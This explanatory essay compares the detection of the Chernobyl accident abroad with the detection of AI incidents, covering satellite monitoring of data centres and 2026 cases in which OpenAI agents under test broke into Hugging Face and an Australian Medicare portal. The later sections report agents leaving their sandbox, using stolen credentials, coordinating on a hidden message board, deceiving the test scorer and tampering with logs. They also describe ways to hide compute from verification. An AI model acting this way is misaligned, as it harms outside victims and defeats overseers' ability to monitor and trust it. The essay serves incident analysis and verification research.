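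Even the contamination near the plant was hard to infer. A Swedish scientist thought that everything within about 10 kilometres had probably become uninhabitable for decades. The Los Angeles Times' *Secrecy Shrouds Extent of Loss* reported that Stanley Auerbach of Oak Ridge National Laboratory considered this plausible but would not endorse it. He said the contamination depended on the local weather and the force of the explosion. A graphite fire might also send up particles so light that they drifted away instead of settling nearby. If so, heavy fallout in Sweden would not mean equally heavy fallout around Chernobyl.

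### Two red spots in a satellite picture

The CIA learned of the accident only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement, according to an internal memo that the National Security Archive has published. Satellite pictures of the site became useful once analysts knew where to look, and even then people misread them.

A Swedish company obtained an American commercial satellite image that showed two bright red spots under bluish smoke, and took the spots for two meltdowns. On 30 April a Pentagon official told reporters that satellite photographs suggested a meltdown in a second reactor. The idea was not absurd. Gittus had wondered whether radiation might drive away or kill the operators of the other three reactors before they could shut the reactors down safely.

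Only one reactor had been destroyed. Harold Denton of America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said the same day that his staff could not confirm the report, and Pentagon officials soon toned it down. The report still made the front pages on 1 May. The cover of an NRC report on the accident shows a satellite image from 29 April with a single circle around the plant and the fire. Such an image can show heat and smoke but not what is burning. To interpret the second spot, analysts needed to know the condition of the neighbouring reactor, and only the Soviet staff could tell them that.

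### False alarms in 1986 and 1988

Relying on signals from outside also meant reacting to accidents that had not happened. One Monday in June 1986, an instrument at Kotka in Finland gave readings of up to 1,800 microroentgen per hour, four and a half times the highest level recorded in the country after Chernobyl. The Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Gauges Goofed* describes how the Finns ruled out a leak. Their analyses found no new radioactivity. The wind was coming from Sweden, which reported normal levels at all twelve of its reactors, and the nearby Finnish plant had no leak. By the next day, the radiation centre was blaming the instrument.

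The Finns could settle the matter quickly because the operators of the most likely sources answered their questions. If the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union, a short distance to the east, the Finns would have had to decide how much to trust a Soviet denial.

That problem arose in February 1988, when a rumour of a new Soviet accident spread through the money markets of London and other European capitals and pushed up the dollar. A Swedish news agency then reported in a single sentence, without giving a source, that a nuclear accident had occurred in the Soviet Union. The Swedish radiation institute began to investigate, and monitoring stations went on alert. A Soviet spokesman called the rumours "completely groundless", and this time the denial was true.

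The Chernobyl cloud had taken more than a day to reach Sweden, so a false report of an accident could circulate for that long before normal readings there began to count against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Rumors Alarm West Europe* reported that many people blamed the rumors on a test message from the IAEA, which was setting up a worldwide alert system for accidents. The agency denied sending one that day, but it had sent one a week earlier, and meteorological officials suspected that somebody had received a garbled version.

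### What the Politburo's group knew about the danger

On 29 April the Politburo formed an operational group to manage the response. Its protocols were secret until Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament, gained access to them in 1991. She copied them on a machine at the newspaper Izvestia after the parliament's copying centre refused, and published them in 1992.

The protocol of 6 May records 3,454 people in hospital, 367 of them with radiation sickness. By 12 May, 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment, and 345 had symptoms of radiation sickness. Two days later Gorbachev gave a figure of 299, which was fairly close to the group's count of the sick, but he did not reveal that roughly ten thousand other people were in hospital. Many may have been there only as a precaution, but their number would have shown how many people the authorities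 thought might have received a dangerous dose. A later CIA report on Soviet energy still mentioned only a little over 300 people needing hospital treatment.

On 8 May the group noted that the health ministry had raised the permitted exposure for the population tenfold, and would allow up to fifty times the old limit in special cases. Yaroshinskaya believes this explains why hospitals soon began to discharge patients in large numbers. She may be right, because someone whose dose exceeded the old limit could fall within the new one, but the protocols do not prove it. Many more people were in hospital four days after the change than two days before it, and some of the patients discharged may have completed their examinations.

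Other decisions affected people long after the first weeks. In June the group allowed children and pregnant women to return to 237 settlements where the estimated dose in the first year would not exceed 10 rem (100 millisieverts), twice the annual limit for Swedish nuclear workers. In August about 10,000 tonnes of contaminated meat were in cold storage, and officials expected another 30,000 by the end of the year. They recommended distributing it around the country and mixing it with ten times as much normal meat in sausages and tinned food.

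Foreign measurements could not reveal these decisions, which largely determined the doses people received. Even Soviet officials lacked information that others had. On 3 July Gorbachev asked the Politburo why it had "first" heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). Izrael replied that the Ukrainian government had received a report on the Saturday morning. Nikolai Slyunkov, the Party leader in Belarus, objected that nobody had sent one to his republic.

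Gorbachev's question is hard to reconcile with the record of 28 April, which shows that Ryzhkov already knew the cloud had reached Vilnius. Gorbachev may have been exaggerating to pressure Izrael, but Swedish reports may also have reached the leadership earlier than the published excerpts from April suggest.

### The emergency rods that could increase the power

The meeting on 3 July was mainly about the cause of the accident. Shcherbina, reporting for the government commission, said the staff's mistakes were the key cause but that design flaws had turned them into a catastrophe. He described RBMK reactors as "potentially dangerous" and proposed that the country stop building stations of this type once it finished the six reactors under construction.

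One flaw in the RBMK was that its power rose as its cooling water boiled. The water absorbs some of the neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so as the water boils, more uranium atoms split, the power rises and still more water boils. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient because they refer to steam bubbles as voids. Shcherbina said the effect was twice as strong as the designers had calculated.

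The rods meant to stop the reactor could make this worse. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When operators fully withdrew a rod, the graphite was in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber could slow it. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. On the night of the accident nearly all of them were withdrawn, so pressing the emergency button could increase the power at first.

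The Politburo announced its findings on 19 July. It said the reactor had exploded during a badly prepared and improperly supervised experiment, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The statement did not describe the sequence of events, and that month a Soviet expert said the country would keep building such reactors, according to *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, a New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past.

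The experts' meeting in Vienna, from 25 to 29 August, was much more informative. The Soviet delegation, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, supplied plant data and a detailed chronology. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called the delegation's report "very frank". The delegates listed the possibility of a positive void coefficient among the reactor's shortcomings, but they attributed the accident mainly to "an extremely improbable combination of violations" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 1986). They also wrote that the emergency rods worked fast enough "to compensate for positive reactivity effects" (changes that speed up the chain reaction).

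Seven weeks earlier, Shcherbina had told the Politburo that inserting the rods could at first have the opposite of the intended effect. At the same session, Legasov said that the reactor's weak spot had been known for 15 years. So officials in Moscow already knew about the problem when the delegation left it out. The emphasis on the operators also suited the Western nuclear industry, which wanted to reassure people about its own plants. Nuclear Engineering International describes how the industry's spokesmen adopted that emphasis.

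The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the IAEA, found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another. It revised its conclusions in 1992 in *The Chernobyl Accident*. Relying on what Soviet experts had said orally in Vienna, the group had originally accused the operators of breaking a rule against running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts. No such rule had existed, and the operators also had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling system. Specialists had discovered the problem with the control rods at Ignalina in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but never made them.

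Foreign analysts had meanwhile worked out the rod problem from the data from Vienna, which showed how power was distributed in the core just before the accident. When they used this distribution in their calculations, some found that steam alone could hardly explain such a rapid surge. They looked for something else that could have sped up the reaction and identified the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987.

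### Data, patients and documents

| Fact | Known to Soviet insiders | Known abroad | How foreigners learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graphite was burning | 26 April 1986 | 29 April 1986 | Soviet requests for advice |
| A second catastrophe was possible | 29 April 1986 | 11 May 1986 | Velikhov's admission |
| The emergency rods could increase the power | 1983 | By 1987 | Plant data and foreign calculations |
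| The designer had known about the rods and not changed them | 1983 | By 1992 | Soviet investigators' report |
| The health ministry had relaxed exposure limits | 8 May 1986 | 1992 | Secret protocols |
| More than 10,000 people were in hospital | 12 May 1986 | 1992 | Secret protocols |

Once foreigners had data from the plant, they could work out a lot using physics, as the discovery about the rods shows. To count the patients, they would have needed access to hospitals or hospital records. Inspecting the wreckage could not have shown what the designer knew in 1983 or which exposure limits the health ministry had approved, because that information was in documents and people's memories.

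A visit did not guarantee access to any of this. Blix's delegation was in the Soviet Union the week the operational group counted 3,454 people in hospital. When the delegation returned to Vienna, the official toll was still two dead and 204 others affected.

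## What traces would an AI incident leave for another state to detect?

Swedish scientists could infer a reactor accident from a filter in Stockholm because of four properties of the fallout. The Soviet authorities could not hold back the material that the burning core kept releasing. The wind carried it across borders. The caesium-134 in it indicated that the source was a reactor. And Sweden already had fairly cheap instruments that could measure it against a known background.

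An AI model is a large file of numbers that a computer uses to produce text, program code or other output. Its developer is the company or body that trains it. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, for instance on computers and networks. All of this happens within computers and the connections between them, and it releases nothing that would set off a radiation monitor, as the Chernobyl fallout did at a Swedish power station. The traces an AI incident leaves depend on what happened.

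### Five kinds of incident

An agent that breaks into someone else's computers leaves the traces most like fallout. It has to send data out of the developer's network, and across a border if the victim is abroad. The victim then has evidence that the developer cannot take back, such as connection records, altered files and programs the agent left behind. But unlike the Chernobyl cloud, which passed over everyone in its path, the agent's messages go to particular machines, so a country without a victim has nothing to examine. A developer who notices can also cut the agent's connection far more quickly than anyone could put out the reactor fire.

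Such evidence reveals less about its source than caesium-134 does. An agent can use the same programs, rented servers and stolen passwords as a human intruder. Great speed might suggest an AI system, but people automate their attacks too. Even a victim who was sure that an agent was responsible would still have to work out which model it was and who was running it, a problem known as attribution. There is also no steady background to compare with, because computers on the internet receive hostile connections all the time.

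Someone who steals a model only copies it, so the developer still has the original and may not notice. The copy can fit on a portable drive. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which anyone can download, consists of 405 billion numbers, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little under two hours, and the developer or its network provider might notice it leaving. Investigators who later found a copy could identify the model almost with certainty by comparing the numbers, but the thief has every reason to hide it. A foreign state that knows about the theft may well have committed it.

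An agent may also evade control inside the developer's systems, for example by switching off the software that monitors it or copying itself to another server in the same company. The only traces may then be records on the developer's computers, which the agent could have altered. A foreign intelligence service could read them only if it had already broken into the company or recruited somebody there.

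When testers discover that a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping to design a weapon, they have a test result, but there has been no accident and nothing outside the laboratory has changed. Similarly, when Soviet specialists discovered the problem with the emergency rods in 1983, no Swedish instrument could have detected it.

When a user causes harm with a model's help, the harm may be obvious to everyone, as when a hospital's computers stop working or people fall ill. The model's role appears only in a record of the conversation, which the developer may have kept. If the user ran a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no record. Similarly, the anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk was obvious, but outsiders could not prove its cause.

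| Incident | Trace | Who could see it | Does it point to its source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent acts on outside computers | Connection records, altered files and programs on the victim's machines | The victim, the victim's government and network operators | Often only to a rented server, and not to a model or developer |
| Theft of a model | Outgoing data and the copy itself | The developer, its network provider and anyone who finds the copy | The copy identifies the model but not necessarily the thief |
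| An agent evades control inside the developer's systems | Internal records | The developer, or a foreign service that is already inside | Yes, for anyone who has the records |
| Testers discover a dangerous capability | Test results and what the staff know | The developer and anyone it tells | Yes, for anyone who has the results |
| A user does harm with a model's help | The harm, and a record of the conversation | Anyone affected can see the harm, but only the user and perhaps the developer have the record | The harm may lead to the user, but seldom to the model |

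A foreign authority with no access to the developer would have the best chance of detecting an incident if it involved an agent on outside computers or a harmful user, though in both cases the authority would need a victim it could reach. To detect other incidents, it could try to monitor the computers that run the models.

### Counting fans from orbit

Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes data centres and chips as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. As a precedent for monitoring, it cites the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I to New START. These treaties allowed each side to check on the other by national technical means, which are a state's own instruments, such as satellites and sensors, for observing another state without its cooperation.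 They also forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring.

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which its operator cannot contain, just as Chernobyl's operators could not contain the fallout from the burning reactor. Unlike the fallout that reached Sweden, the heat does not travel to other countries, but the cooling equipment is often visible from above.

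*Methodology*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how its researchers use cooling and power equipment to find and measure data centres. They usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report or their own earlier work, and then study satellite images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of freshly cleared land there and compared the buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be just as big, but it has lorries and loading areas around its edges.

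To estimate the power of the computers, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans:

power of the computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to about 212 megawatts.

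Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's results with another figure, such as the number of chips, the results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because the researchers had used the same figures to tune the model. They expect an estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. The estimate for a 100-megawatt site could therefore easily be anywhere from 71 to 140 megawatts.

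Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though a single data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Satellite images are most useful for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a planned 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken earlier that month showed that even the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Analysts could correct the company's account without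 visiting Ajman, but they knew which site to watch because the company had already announced the project.

### How small a site can escape notice?

Unannounced data centres are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local authorities often publish permits, so coverage of a secretive country would probably be lower.

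*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a computing facility can be before detection methods begin to fail. It puts the threshold for reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips), or 10 megawatts. Below that size, the facility's cooling equipment starts to look like that of other buildings.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
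|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Similar units serve 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

The threshold rests largely on one test of a program for recognising data centres, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to set a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

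False alarms matter as much as misses when analysts search a whole country. If a program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres from scratch, since many look like other industrial buildings. These tests also concern sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

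### Heat, sound and electricity

A thermal image can help show whether a finished building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at 3.5 metres per pixel. Its operator, SatVu, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that such images can show when a data centre starts working. SatVu is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible for a large site with outdoor cooling equipment.

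An operator could try to hide the heat by putting the computers under water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculated whether a submerged site of 150 to 200 megawatts would warm the sea enough for a satellite to detect it. They assumed that natural variation would hide a rise of 0.3 °C. For a site 100 metres wide, with the heat mixing through the top 10 metres of water, the slowest current that would keep the rise below this level is

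200 million watts ÷ (4 million joules per cubic metre per °C × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

Coastal currents are usually much faster than that. In calm water the sea could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a lake or a sheltered bay would be a poor hiding place.

The site's transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the country's electricity supply, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from the coast, so a foreign state would probably have to place the microphone inside them. It would then have to distinguish the site from ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations, which hum at the same frequency. Teague and colleagues note that detecting a signal does not establish who or what produced it, a difficulty that victims of computer intrusions also face.

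Building and repairing an underwater data centre would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Training a large model also requires frequent repairs by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a data centre would be better hidden on land, disguised as an ordinary industrial building.

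Electricity use could reveal a disguised data centre, which draws a large and almost constant load day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. The readings also belong to the power company, so a foreign state would need the company's cooperation or have to break into its systems, whereas anyone in Stockholm could collect Chernobyl fallout with a fan and a filter.

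### Where the chips went

A state could also look for hidden capacity by tracing chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, those chips would fill about ten 100-megawatt sites.

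Smuggling is one reason for the gap. By the end of 2025, allegations of chips diverted to China or missing covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is a quarter of the capacity China is thought to have imported legally or produced itself. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI is still almost certain that the true total is higher, because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

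Inspecting the chips does not entirely solve the problem. In written testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen cited a press investigation into smugglers who had already sent servers to China when they learned of a coming inspection. They put copies of the servers' serial numbers on other machines. Chips could report their location electronically, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering.

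Even a perfect register would show only where the computing capacity was. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its capacity without requiring providers to identify their customers, or something similar. In the United States, too, Epoch AI often cannot find out which company uses a data centre, because the rental agreements are secret.

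### Two sites of 100 megawatts

Two hypothetical data centres are identical, each built to the plan announced for Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts, and each running thousands of agents that write and test software. The agents at the first site stay within their limits, but some at the second get round their restrictions, switch off the software that monitors them and start using passwords they were not meant to have.

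An analyst with satellite images would find the same halls, substations and cooling units at both sites, and would make the same rough estimate of computing capacity. For 100 megawatts, Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and those of Teague and colleagues about 67,000. The number could be lower still with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents for a 170-megawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, or about 48,000 per 100 megawatts.

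Thermal images would also look the same during an incident as during normal work, because a chip running an agent that is breaking into a computer gives off about as much heat as one running an agent that is correcting a program. If the misbehaving agents occupied 1,000 chips, those chips would draw perhaps 1.5 megawatts, far less than the error in the estimate for the whole site. Better instruments would not help much, since the chips would have been running anyway. Even a meter on the power line that was accurate to the watt might show nothing that an analyst could recognise as misconduct.

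The developer's response might be easier to detect. If staff at the second site discovered what was happening and shut down several halls, the site would use less power and its cooling equipment would give off less heat. A thermal satellite might record the change if it passed over at the right time. But operators also shut down equipment to repair or replace it, and a developer that wanted to avoid attention could prevent the drop in heat by giving the chips other work. Even a recorded drop could have many innocent explanations, much as the off-scale reading in Finland could have come from a broken instrument.

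At Chernobyl, losing control of the reactor destroyed it, and satellites could photograph the damage. Aerial photographs can also expose wrongdoing at a data centre when the wrongdoing is physical. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. The photographs did not show how the models inside were behaving.

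### Does the nuclear comparison work for software?

Some researchers expect states' own intelligence services to learn a good deal about a rival's AI activity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if current trends hold, the largest training run in two years could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 250 times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection becomes reliable. They add that combining independent methods improves the chance of detection, so sales records or an informant may reveal a site that satellites miss.

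Intelligence services can also watch people. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to the most advanced AI development. A service could intercept their messages, follow payments for chips and look for unusual hiring. If somebody at the developer described an incident in an email, a service that intercepted it could learn of the incident without satellite imagery.

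Scher nevertheless thinks AI research is harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because it requires relatively few chips. He cites a finding that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations in the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work at that scale fail at a larger one, so anyone who wants to advance the most capable models still has to use more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

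Large sites may also become less necessary. In February 2025, the newsletter Import AI reported that Google DeepMind had greatly reduced the data that computers must exchange when training a model across several distant sites. If developers can spread their work over many ordinary buildings, searching for a few huge ones would be much less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore lists large, scattered collections of chips, along with hidden data centres, among the things that a verification system must rule out.

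Even sceptics of satellite imagery accept that it has some use. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is hard to tell from images how many chips a data centre has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images cannot show the chips, but argues that they offer an independent check on construction and a rough estimate of capacity. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful, and think it could be possible within a few years to check what the chips are doing. But their scheme requires special hardware inside the data centres, so it needs the host's consent, which Sweden's filters did not.

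The two sides are partly answering different questions. Most research on detection concerns treaties that would limit computing capacity. A hidden data centre would violate such a treaty, so finding the building would expose the violation. An incident can also happen in a data centre whose location everyone knows. If the optimists are right about satellites and chips, other states will know where most large incidents could happen, but they will still need another way to learn that one has happened.

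Intercepted messages and informants are the most promising substitute for physical traces such as fallout, and they could plausibly expose an incident sometimes. But a government could not use this evidence as freely as Sweden used its own. Sweden could publish its measurements, and Danish and Finnish scientists could confirm the rise in radiation with their own instruments. A government that published an intercepted email would risk losing its source, and if the developer called the email a forgery, outsiders would have no measurements of their own to settle the matter.

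## How did the AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

In mid-July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, discovered that an AI agent had broken into their systems, but they did not know whose it was. In most of the other incidents that arose in developers' own tests, the developer searched old records, found that one of its agents had entered somebody else's computers, and told the owner, who usually had not noticed.

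### Hugging Face, 11 to 21 July

The break-in lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company detected it earlier that week. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate serious security signals from the many harmless ones, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Investigators then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstructed the sequence of events in hours, which would usually have taken days.

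The investigators first tried to analyse the records with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator quoting an attack from somebody carrying one out. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own computers.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, five days after the break-in began. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether the intruder had reached any of its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this enquiry to the 16th.) In 1986 Forsmark's managers searched their own reactors for a leak that came from elsewhere. OpenAI made the opposite mistake and apparently saw itself only as a possible victim.

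OpenAI describes in its technical report on the incident how it learned otherwise. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen the same ones. Its investigators had also found the outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

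The two companies solved the case by comparing records. Hugging Face might eventually have solved it alone from the server name, but it is unclear when its staff found the name or whether they could tell whose server it was.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. By then it could hardly have kept quiet, because its staff had given Hugging Face a decisive clue by asking about the stolen passwords before they realised what the agents had done. The quick announcement is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave if it alone knew. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who said he strongly believed "there was no malicious intent". It was not clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police.

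### What the victim could tell about its attacker

On 16 July, Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous system had carried out the whole intrusion, since thousands of actions had come from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. It also noted, correctly, that the agents seemed to be using software built for security research. The traces of most computer intrusions would not allow inferences that go this far.

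The company could not identify the model, the people running it or their purpose. It thought the model might be either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a downloadable one that had none, but both possibilities were wrong. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used internally and never meant to release. Some came from a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, with reduced safeguards.

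FOA's scientists faced the same limit in 1986, when they could choose only among Soviet reactors they already knew about. Even a perfect method for recognising a model by its behaviour would have helped little in the OpenAI case, because nobody outside the company had a sample of the research model's behaviour to compare.

Hugging Face also misjudged the agents' purpose, through no fault of its own. It described an attacker running a campaign, but the agents were trying to complete their test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold something useful for it. A stolen password looks the same in the victim's records whether a criminal, a spy or an AI agent under test took it. Staff at a defence ministry would have had good reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service, and a wrong guess could have been dangerous.

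### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym, and those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

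The server broke down late on 4 July under the load from the agents. An investigation the next day found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet by another route. The incident responders did not yet appreciate that the agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

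Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The Finns had also explained away high readings before the alarm at Forsmark, but OpenAI's staff had better information. By 27 June they knew that the activity was real and which test had produced it, so their mistake was misjudging how much it mattered. They could also have stopped it at the source, whereas the Finns had no control over the burning reactor in Ukraine.

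The discovery depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July went off because agents were interfering with OpenAI's own systems, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, the company would have needed another reason to look. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and claims that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company was judging the monitoring against a case whose outcome it already knew.

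### Six days on the premises

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside account, appeared the same day. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies AI safety. They had spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings a day later. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used the improvised message board. They had also tried to deceive the software that scored the test and, as part of that, to tamper with logs. Anyone reconstructing an incident from a developer's records therefore has to allow for the possibility that agents altered them.

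No foreigner had comparable access to Chernobyl in the summer of 1986. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the cases they mark.

But OpenAI decided which period counted as the incident, and the warnings of May and June came before it. Most of what is known about those warnings comes from the company's own report. The company deserves some credit for including them, whereas the Soviet delegation in Vienna kept quiet about the faulty rods.

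### An email to Services Australia

The Australian Medicare portal case is a better test of what a developer does when the victim suspects nothing. The portal provides statistics, mostly to researchers, about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into the portal and read non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The government tabled these documents in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The agent entered the portal between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, and nobody in Australia noticed. Most early reports give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

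After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching the records of billions of test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Australian case. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The figure of 84 days comes from counting from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

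The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. The public heard on 24 September, when Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, spoke to reporters in New York.

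Albanese justifiably complained about OpenAI's delay. The company took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and then at least 29 more to report it. The search explains the first delay better than the second. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly later that month that the company was working through huge amounts of data, contacting those affected and prioritizing the most severe cases, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. The portal may have been a low priority, because Albanese called its contents non-sensitive and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

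Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had not detected the breach. The government then took two weeks after the email to announce the breach. The tabled messages show that officials worried OpenAI might go public before the government was ready. This worry may have sped up the announcement, as the prospect of foreign detection may have sped up Moscow's, but the government could also have been waiting for its technicians to finish.

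A developer's notice does not settle what happened, either. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that OpenAI's models had also visited three other Australian sites, including one run by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said those visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before turning to the Medicare portal. Marles was right that the agent obtained only public information from the institute, but "entirely normal" was too generous.

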